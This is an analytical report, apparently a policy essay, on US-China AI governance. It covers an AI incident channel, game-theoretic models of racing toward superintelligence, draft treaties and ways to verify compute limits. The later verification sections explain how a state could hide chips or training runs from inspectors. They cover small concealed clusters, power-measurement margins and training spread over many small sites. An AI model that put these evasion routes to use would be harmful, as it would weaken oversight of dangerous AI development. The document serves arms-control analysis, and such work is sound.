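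VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither version appears in any written statement released after the talks. The 2024 pledge was narrower, but both governments put it in writing. Bessent's account is evidence of what the leaders discussed, but it doesn't show that either military has accepted a rule.

Human involvement can also mean very little if the person has almost no time to check the decision, as when an officer has ten seconds to approve a strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. He said that unless the two sides define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

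Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The article calls three-way nuclear arms negotiations unrealistic for now because China's arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Talks on avoiding accidents don't require equal arsenals, so they may be easier to start.

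### What these steps leave out

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). He told reporters afterwards that the United States would not slow down. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

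Chinese officials talk more about safety and want the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, but they haven't offered to hold back their own companies either. Foreign Minister Wang Yi has said that China gives development and safety equal weight and wants to fit good brakes before taking to the road. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan (李豔) quotes this remark and compares China and the United States to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither will pause alone, she writes, because each fears losing the initiative in computing, military AI and technical standards.

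Li heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at CICIR, a Beijing think tank with links to China's Ministry of State Security. She proposes a system for risk warnings and incident reports, with red lines for highly dangerous behaviour. Her proposal is close to what Bessent describes, so the two sides may be able to agree on triggers even though they disagree about chips.

Little is publicly known about how the channel will work. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. The next table compares the channel with its Cold War predecessors.

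| Requirement | 1963 hotline | 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | US-China AI channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named contacts | Operators on duty day and night | Naval attachés and senior officers | Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but no public contact for incidents |
| Agreed triggers | Left to the leaders | Collisions, other incidents and planned dangerous activities | "Incidents", with no public definition |
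| Time limit | None | 3 to 5 days' notice of planned dangerous activities | None announced |
| Minimum content | None | Standard signals between ships | None announced |
| Tests | Every hour | Yearly review meetings | None announced |

The hotline was useful without rules on when to use it or what messages must contain, because leaders used it for rare emergencies they already knew about. An AI channel has to handle incidents that start inside companies, so it needs more detailed rules.

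A working channel would make the deterrence described earlier less dangerous. In the earlier example, about two in three alarms about a rival's bid for dominance were false. If the rival could explain four-fifths of the false alarms, only about 30 percent of the remaining alarms would be false. But a rival that really was making a bid would use the channel to lie. If its lies worked a fifth of the time, the chance of detecting a real bid would fall from 90 percent to 72 percent. Explanations therefore need evidence that the other side can check.

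These measures don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. The leader could report every incident on time while automating its research as quickly as it liked, and the follower would have just as much reason to fear falling behind. The Incidents at Sea Agreement didn't limit the size of the two navies either. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in a separate treaty, signed a day later.

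Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Beijing can accept that arrangement for handling incidents, because preventing a mistaken war benefits both sides. It would have much less reason to accept limits that kept it in second place.

### The G20 summit in Miami

The next planned meeting is the G20 summit of large economies, near Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 4 December Trump said that Xi would attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). According to a Romanian report, *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026), he said only that China would be represented, without naming anyone. The Romanian report lists new technologies, deregulation and energy security among the summit's main themes.

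Trade may take up most of any meeting between the two leaders. They still have to settle the planned tariff cuts, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China has also threatened countermeasures against the new chip controls. Because the same two officials lead the trade talks and the AI dialogue, a breakdown over chips could interrupt both.

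Bessent and He could make the channel more reliable without settling any of those disputes. They could name duty officers outside the trade teams, publish a short list of incidents that require notifying the other side, and exchange a first test message. If Beijing answered a call during a trade dispute, that would be better evidence that the channel works than another summit statement.

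## Negotiating limits on AI development

A crisis channel can keep an accident from starting a war, but it doesn't stop the race. Agreeing to limit AI development is a bigger concession, because a government has to give up something it wants in return for its rival's promise to do the same. Whether that is in its interest depends largely on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

### When restraint pays

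Suppose two equal rivals can each race to superintelligence or hold back. A state gets 100 if it wins, 20 if it loses, and 50 if both hold back. If one or both race, there is a probability p of disaster, which leaves both with 0.

If both race, each has an even chance of winning and expects 60(1 − p). Mutual restraint is better when

50 > 60(1 − p), or p > 1/6.

A state that races alone will win unless there is a disaster, so its expected payoff is 100(1 − p), where p is the probability of disaster. If p is below one half, this is more than the 50 it would get if both states held back. A state that holds back while its rival races expects only 20(1 − p), so the best response to a racing rival is always to race.

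| Chance of disaster | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 50 | 54 | 18 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 70 | 50 | 42 | 14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 40 | 50 | 24 | 8 | Assurance game |

In a deadlock, both governments prefer racing to accepting limits, so there is no deal to make. A negotiator can only try to change what they believe about the danger or the benefits of winning, for instance by arranging joint tests of dangerous models.

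In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both held back, but each gains by cheating. A negotiator therefore has to make cheating worse, on average, than holding back. Suppose that detecting a cheater early only starts an open race. If p is 30 percent, a cheater gets 70 if undetected and 42 if detected, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of early detection reaches 71 percent. That threshold rises to 94 percent if p is 20 percent and falls to 42 percent if p is 40 percent.

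In an assurance game, each side would race only out of fear that the other will, so the negotiator has to make each side confident enough that the other will hold back. If p is 60 percent, a state should hold back when it is at least 62 percent sure that its rival will. If p is 80 percent, it needs to be only 21 percent sure.

The example requires a one-in-two chance of disaster because it treats disaster as only slightly worse than losing. A government that considers human extinction far worse will be in an assurance game at a lower risk. If p is 15 percent, such a government no longer gains by racing alone once it values disaster below −233.

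Two governments in the same race can also estimate p differently. If Washington puts p at 10 percent and Beijing puts it at 60, Beijing wants an agreement but Washington sees no reason to negotiate.

### What a lead does to each side's interests

Now suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning. In a mutual race it expects 92(1 − p), while the follower expects 28(1 − p). If restraint still gives each side 50, the follower prefers it at any level of risk, but the leader prefers it only when p exceeds 46 percent.

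An unequal agreement can solve this. A larger lead increases the share the leader needs, but the two sides' expectations from racing always add up to 120(1 − p). Restraint is worth 100 in total, so both can gain from it whenever p exceeds one in six, as long as they can divide the 100 unequally. With p at 30 percent, the leader needs at least 64 and the follower at least 20.

Cheating by the other side is a greater risk for the follower than for the leader. If a leader with a seven-month lead stops completely and the follower cheats, the leader still stays ahead for about seven months. If the leader cheats, the follower falls further behind from the first day. The follower therefore mainly needs reassurance that the leader will comply, while the leader mainly needs good terms.

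### Is the race an assurance game?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their survival. They then argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous:

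- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the project finishes.
- Only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage, and rapid progress leaves the least time to learn how to control the system.
- Whoever controls an AI that can defeat foreign armies could also use it to take over at home.

A state has to avoid all three dangers to win. If each independently had a 21 percent chance of ruining the outcome, the total risk would be 51 percent, just enough to make the example above an assurance game.

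In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the result depends on the payoffs they chose, in which a state that races alone gets only a fifth of what it would get if both cooperated. In the earlier example, p would have to be about 88 percent to produce the same threshold.

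The choice can easily go the other way, as another of their examples shows. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 percent.

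Katzke and Futerman's military assumption is also doubtful at today's pace, when a seven-month lead probably wouldn't be enough to defeat a nuclear power. They could fairly answer that this removes the main reason to race. But companies would still have commercial reasons to continue, and an agreement would have to restrain a profitable industry. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems to be the weakest part of their argument, because the companies closest to building superintelligence sell their models to the public.

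### Would a leader agree to pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. A state that races develops AI faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent risk of disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The paper varies C, the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.

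When the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, each state will keep to a mutual pause if

C ≥ 5.18 × (rival's chance of winning) − 1.

| Leader's chance of winning | C at which the leader keeps to a mutual pause | C at which the follower does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 88% | Any | 3.6 |

A larger lead makes pausing easier for the leader and harder for the follower. In the last row, if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". They also find that a smaller prize for winning, or more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. Doubling their measure of uncertainty lowers the threshold for equal rivals from 1.6 to 0.8.

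A lead has the opposite effect here from its effect in the simple example, because restraint means something different in the two models. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one side still wins when both pause, with the same odds as in a race. A pause in their model works like a perfectly safe race, so the leader gives up almost nothing. In the last row, a leader that paused alone would still have a 62 percent chance of beating a follower that kept racing.

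A real moratorium would stop both sides from winning. If a mutual pause gave each side half the value of a safe win, the follower would keep to it at any C, but the leader in the last row would keep to it only if C were at least 2.2. So which side resists an agreement depends heavily on whether the terms preserve the lead.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. In their model, each state chooses only once and the race ends when one of them wins, although in reality a loser might carry on and cause its own disaster.

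They argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This is good evidence of concern, but a government gives up far less by founding an institute than by halting development. The latest government action they list is from May 2024, and President Trump has since refused to slow down. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the letters they cite.

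### Talking a rival into a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country that races could lose to its rival, provoke a war or lose control of its AI. They doubt that the United States and China are in an all-out race yet, but think China might feel compelled to race if American talk convinced it that a race was under way.

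An assurance game can end in a race that neither country wants. Suppose the threshold p is 60 percent, meaning that restraint is Beijing's best choice only if it is more than 60 percent confident that the United States will also show restraint. If that confidence fell from 70 percent to 50, racing would become Beijing's best choice.

Rendall and colleagues consider preventive war less likely than Katzke and Futerman do. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Such a war would be more likely if AI were visibly improving itself.

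They are also less optimistic about limits. They expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They think governments may do better to steer AI towards defensive uses and work together on safety research. Dung also co-wrote Roussel and colleagues' paper, so the two papers are not fully independent, but they reach different conclusions about a moratorium.

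### The advantage of cheating

Opponents of limits argue that any agreement favours the side that breaks it. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The warning was about the United States stopping alone, but the argument also applies to mutual limits, since a side that cheats in the simple example does so well because its rival has stopped.

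Appeals to a shared danger will have little effect on the government most likely to cheat, because it is also the one that worries least about disaster. A rule that both the United States and China sign might in practice bind only the United States, because journalists, courts and employees who resign and speak out can expose violations by American companies, while Beijing can more easily order a company to keep quiet.

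The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a bad precedent for limits on AI development. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, and both superpowers signed the treaty, but it had no routine inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, and Western governments didn't understand its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

This is a convincing case against an agreement that relies on trust. How strongly it counts against other agreements depends on how much a country that cheated could achieve before the other side noticed. Suppose both countries halted and China secretly carried on at its present pace. It would need about seven months to catch up with the United States, or longer if it could use only a small number of hidden chips. If the United States found out after four months, it would still be ahead. But if automation made the secret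 project five times faster, China could catch up in six weeks.

China would have at least as much reason to worry about American cheating as the United States would about Chinese cheating, because the United States would start with a lead. Both governments can also run secret projects without an agreement, so a fair comparison is between secret projects under an agreement that sets some limits and secret projects without any limits.

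### MIRI's draft agreement

Researchers have been drafting treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A newer draft from MIRI is detailed enough to show what the difficulties are.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Further training of existing models could use up to 10^23 operations.

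Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

The draft also restricts research, because a limit on compute alone would become less effective as methods improved. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, then after five years a legal run of 10^24 operations could achieve what now takes 2.4 × 10^26. Scher and colleagues would stop most of this progress by banning research that leads towards superintelligence and tracking the people able to do it. They estimate that top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers.

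The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council whose decisions need both countries' consent. Scher and colleagues think a deal between only these two would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore propose bringing in nearly every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, threatening sanctions.

They acknowledge that losing the American lead is a drawback. People could keep using existing AI, so American companies would probably have the better products for a while, but those companies could no longer use their extra compute to extend the lead. By the reasoning above, the US government would accept this only if it thought the risk of disaster was high or got something in return.

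A country accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The council could then call for more monitoring, inspections or sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb a project that aimed at superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

The weak point is that the council must also unanimously approve any inspection of a suspected site. Washington and Beijing could each veto inspections of their own data centres and penalties against themselves. They would still have their own intelligence services and the right to take forceful action without the council's permission. A serious dispute between them over a blocked inspection could therefore lead towards sabotage, which an agreement is supposed to make less likely.

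### Other designs

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, calls for deliberately pacing frontier AI development. For the leader, pacing has an advantage over a halt. If the follower secretly keeps working at full speed, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months when the leader works at half speed, but only seven months when the leader halts. If both sides slow down equally, the capability gap stays the same and the lead time grows.

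If one side cheats, the other can also punish it simply and credibly by speeding up again. But progress is hard to measure from outside, and slowing the race only delays the dangers unless safety researchers solve them first.

**Capability red lines.** Governments could negotiate a red line like those proposed for deterrence, such as a ban on fully automated AI research. The leader would reach the line first and have to wait there while the follower continued, losing its lead after seven months. A leader would therefore find it harder to obey the agreement near the line than to sign it while the line was far away.

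The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, discussed the idea of a joint multinational project in November 2025. If the leading powers built advanced AI together and gave up their separate projects, none would have a lead over the others. The present leader would contribute the most chips and know-how and would expect a larger say. A member that left would take much of that knowledge with it. A project that included only the United States and its allies would be a stronger competitor to China and would not limit the race at all. Rendall and colleagues think that plans for an international monopoly face some of the same obstacles as early plans to control atomic energy.

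A leader can make any of these agreements more attractive by sharing the benefits of winning, which makes second place less frightening. Suppose the winner gives the loser 20 of its 100 points, so that winning is worth 80 and losing is worth 40. Racing alone then stops being worthwhile when p reaches 37.5 percent, down from 50. With p at 60 percent, a state needs to be only 31 percent sure that its rival will hold back, half as sure as before.

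The follower has to believe that the leader will still share once it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Regular access to useful AI services is more convincing than a promise of future profits, although access to the best models would also let the follower distil them. Sharing safety methods carries less risk, and no country gains when its rival loses control of a weapon or an AI system. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

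| Design | What it limits | Who has to join | What happens to the lead | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training compute, chip clusters and research | The US and China, then nearly everyone | The leader can no longer extend it | Inspections and sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Pacing | The speed of development | Every country with a frontier project | The capability gap stays and the lead time grows | The others speed up again |
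| Capability red lines | Particular abilities | Every country approaching the line | It disappears as the follower reaches the line | The others must first agree that a model crossed it |
| Joint project | Separate national projects | All the leading powers | Members share it | Members may restart their own projects |
| Benefit sharing | Nothing by itself | The leader and its followers | It stays but is worth less | The follower can withdraw from other limits |

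### Leaders that accepted limits

Leading powers have accepted limits while they were ahead, usually on terms that protected their position. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States could each have five tons of battleships for every three allowed to Japan. Japan accepted the ratio but came to resent it, and left the treaty at the end of 1936.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space, though both could still test underground. The United States had far more nuclear weapons at the time. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told senators that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong American superiority.

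The side that is ahead can also regret refusing a limit. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union soon put multiple warheads on its own missiles, many of which were larger than American ones and could carry more. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the freeze, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads.

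In 1969, President Nixon gave up biological weapons, a whole category of arms. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it was not giving up an advantage that it considered decisive.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States came closest to offering such a sacrifice in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working. Baruch also insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators.

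The Soviet Union instead wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and work out controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto. At the end of December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme and open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to build more. Most members of the United Nations sided with Washington at the time, so if the Soviet Union had given up its veto, its rivals would have judged its conduct.

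The Soviet Union also had a good alternative to accepting the plan. Its own bomb programme was already under way and succeeded three years later. The plan asked it to accept an inferior position that it expected to escape by racing. It might not have accepted any plan with intrusive inspections, whether inspections or disarmament came first. Washington was unwilling to disarm first and trust that the inspections would follow.

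MIRI's draft agreement avoids the dispute over who gets a veto by giving one to both the United States and China, but each could then block the council from punishing it. A working agreement probably needs a penalty that doesn't depend on a vote, such as the other parties' right to resume development.

The episode also bears on Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to build a healthy lead first and then use its strength to establish an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would neither start a preventive war while the United States built superintelligence nor refuse the American terms afterwards. In 1946 the Soviet Union did not accept American terms even though the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb. A seven-month lead gives the United States less leverage than that monopoly did, and China has good reason to think it can keep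 up.

Neither side would have to disarm first if both took smaller steps at the same time. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with a joint promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The two governments would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and give advance notice of large training runs, and only after that would they agree to limits. Advance notice of training runs would be a sensible next step after the incident channel, because it would require little of either side and each could compare the notices with what its intelligence services already know.

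## Verifying limits on AI development

A government that agrees to limit AI development will want to check that its rival is doing the same. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that the right tools would let the US and China slow down without naively trusting each other.

Most proposals concentrate on chips because, unlike ideas, they are things inspectors can count and examine. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, set out an early scheme in which AI chips would regularly save snapshots of the models they were training. Inspectors would then take the records from a sample of chips and compare them with what the owner had declared.

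Checking a whole country takes several steps, and the tools for some steps are much more developed than the tools for others. The readiness column below mostly follows *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assessed 20 mechanisms.

| Step | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | A registry that follows each chip from the factory | Needs engineering but no new research |
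| Locate them | Timed signals between chips and trusted servers | Needs engineering for a software version, research for one that resists tampering |
| Find undeclared sites | Satellites, power records, spies and whistleblowers | Ready for large sites, weak for small ones |
| Tell what declared sites are computing | Inspections, meters, repeating samples of the work, monitoring hardware | Inspections are ready, but most of the rest needs research |
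| Confirm it without exposing secrets | Confidential computing and a jointly run data centre | Needs research and construction |

### How long a cheat needs

How good these tools have to be depends on the breakout time, which is how long a party that breaks the agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. If that takes one large training run,

breakout time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second from each chip).

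A forbidden training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take about four years on 10,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 145 days on 100,000 of them. The larger cluster would draw roughly 150 megawatts, at least as much as 100,000 American homes.

Four years would give inspectors plenty of time, but better methods shorten it. If methods improve threefold in a year, a training run started a year later would reach the same capability on the smaller cluster in about 16 months instead of 48. The total time is shortest if the cheat waits 16 months and then trains for 11, so the breakout time for 10,000 chips is about 27 months.

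The next table shows how many chips a cheater would need to finish within a year if methods kept improving threefold each year, a rate near the low end of current estimates.

| Start of the run | Operations needed | Chips needed to finish in a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 × 10^26 | 39,600 | 59 MW |
| In 1 year | 1.7 × 10^26 | 13,200 | 20 MW |
| In 2 years | 5.6 × 10^25 | 4,400 | 7 MW |
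| In 3 years | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1,500 | 2 MW |

An agreement that bans training runs above a certain size would have to lower that limit by two-thirds every year to keep banning the same capability. Each reduction would bring more harmless projects under the rules and give inspectors more sites to watch.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that would ban runs above a set size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The 10,000-chip cluster would reach the lowest limit in three days and the highest in eight years.

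Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that such agreements cannot hold back a given capability forever. They propose using verification to monitor the newest capabilities while governments prepare defences against them. That is a more realistic goal than a permanent ban, unless an agreement also stops the research that improves AI methods.

### Counting the chips

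A registry would give each new chip an identity and record its movements until it is destroyed. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies can make frontier chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. For now, a factory for such chips would be too large and complex to hide. The registry would also have to cover the factories that supply Huawei, so Chinese officials would have to let inspectors in.

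Existing chips are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. More research could probably trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

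A million chips would fill 100 clusters of 10,000. The registry would have to be accurate to about one chip in 2,000 to rule out a single such cluster by counting alone.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has faced a similar problem. South Africa had already built and dismantled six nuclear bombs when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors had to use years of operating records to work out how much weapons-grade uranium it had made, and they succeeded largely because South Africa cooperated.

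Chips are easier to count than some nuclear materials, because they are separate objects. A plant that processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could lose track of 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. A data centre that loses chips can at least count exactly how many are missing.

### Locating them

A trusted server can check where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so

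distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2.

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. Answers to several servers narrow down the chip's location. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

Remote location checks would catch chips that were sold to one country and smuggled to another. They wouldn't identify the building or show what the chips were doing. A chip that stops responding could be broken, switched off or at a hidden site, so the owner would have to account for every unresponsive chip, if necessary by producing it.

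In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software for its chips that customers could choose to install. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that bills before Congress would require location trackers on some chips.

The most relevant of them is the Chip Security Act. The Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill by November, but the administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act is likely to become law.

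Reports conflict on what the Chip Security Act would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a House committee's statement that the Commerce Department would have to put location verification in place. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version another House committee passed 42–0 in March wouldn't force companies to install tracking or remote shut-off features, and would let them count some of their existing security practices instead. Analysts shouldn't assume that exported chips will report their locations until they have seen the final text and the Commerce Department's rules.

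Even a strict export control would only help Washington. A treaty would also have to let Beijing check where American companies keep their chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible tracking and shut-off features in chips made for the Chinese market, so Beijing is unlikely to accept a system that only Americans control. Location checks without a remote off-switch would be easier for it to accept.

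### Finding undeclared sites

Chips missing from the count could be in an undeclared data centre. Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed every one below that. They assume that each chip needs about one kilowatt, so 10 MW would power 10,000 chips. At the 1.5 kilowatts assumed in the example above, it would power about 6,700.

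A data centre with 10,000 chips usually needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd next to a small building. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

Electricity records do not reliably distinguish AI data centres from smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, which also draw power steadily day and night. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, which is too many to visit.

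These figures are for data centres whose owners aren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten say a determined state might hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their 10 MW limit comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A country could also spread a training run over many small sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. These models are far smaller than Z.ai's 750-billion-parameter model, and nobody knows whether the technique can work for frontier models. If it can, looking for large buildings will become much less useful.

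People working on an AI project may notice violations that satellites miss. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. With 30 people, it would be 26 percent. A government would pick loyal staff for a secret project, so the real chances would be lower, and automated research would reduce the number of people who needed to know.

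The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would also require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. These measures might work well inside the United States and in the countries that smugglers pass through, but a Chinese engineer who reported a state project to a foreign inspector would risk far more than losing a job.

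The nuclear record suggests that human sources matter a great deal. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and Western intelligence agencies had found the one at Fordow before the United States, Britain and France announced it in 2009. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on such agencies too, and would need a way to assess tips from governments with their own motives.

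### Telling what declared sites are computing

Inspectors could visit declared data centres as soon as both governments agreed, and Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use. But an inspector can't tell by looking at chips whether they are being used to train a banned model or to answer customers' questions.

The simplest technical clue to AI training is its pattern of power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training from these patterns with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the owners in those tests weren't trying to disguise anything, and Ansari found no systematic tests against owners who were.

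Shavit's snapshots provide stronger evidence. A developer declares the data, code and settings it used, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of the training to check that the results nearly match. Inspectors need to check only a small share of a country's chips. Suppose a country has a million declared chips and uses 10,000 of them in a banned run. If the chips' records are reliable, checking 300 chips at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one from that run. If the run uses only 1,000 chips, inspectors have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

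This method catches a false description of a training run, but the owner can leave other work out of the records. Inspectors can look for undeclared work by measuring the total power the chips use and subtracting what the declared work should need. These estimates are imprecise, and with an error of 5 percent, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. Those 5,000 chips would need eight years to complete the run in the example today, but less than 11 months after two more years of improvement in methods.

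**Inference used for training.** A rule that limits training but not inference, the use of a finished model, would leave a large gap. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then learns from the best ones, so much of the computing is inference. Distillation also relies on inference. Adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it originally. For the run in the example, 10,000 chips could do 1 percent of the computing in about two weeks. Inspectors will therefore also have to examine large inference sites. Accounting for all the work at a site is safer than sorting it into training and inference.

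Monitoring hardware could make these checks more precise. It can be part of the chip itself or a separate device:

- **On-chip meters** count the operations that a chip performs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but its designers built them for finding faults, and they don't resist tampering. One proposed design for a secure meter would take up less than 1 percent of the chip.
- **Network taps** record a sample of the data that passes between chips or servers, which inspectors compare with the declared work. The strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips.
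- **Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs)**, a design by James Petrie and colleagues, put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. It watches everything that goes in or out, keeps records that outsiders can check, and erases its secret keys if someone breaks the seal. It could also refuse to run banned work.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of a FlexHEG will work, but say that making it physically secure could take several years and that early versions may be less secure. Nobody has yet published how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.

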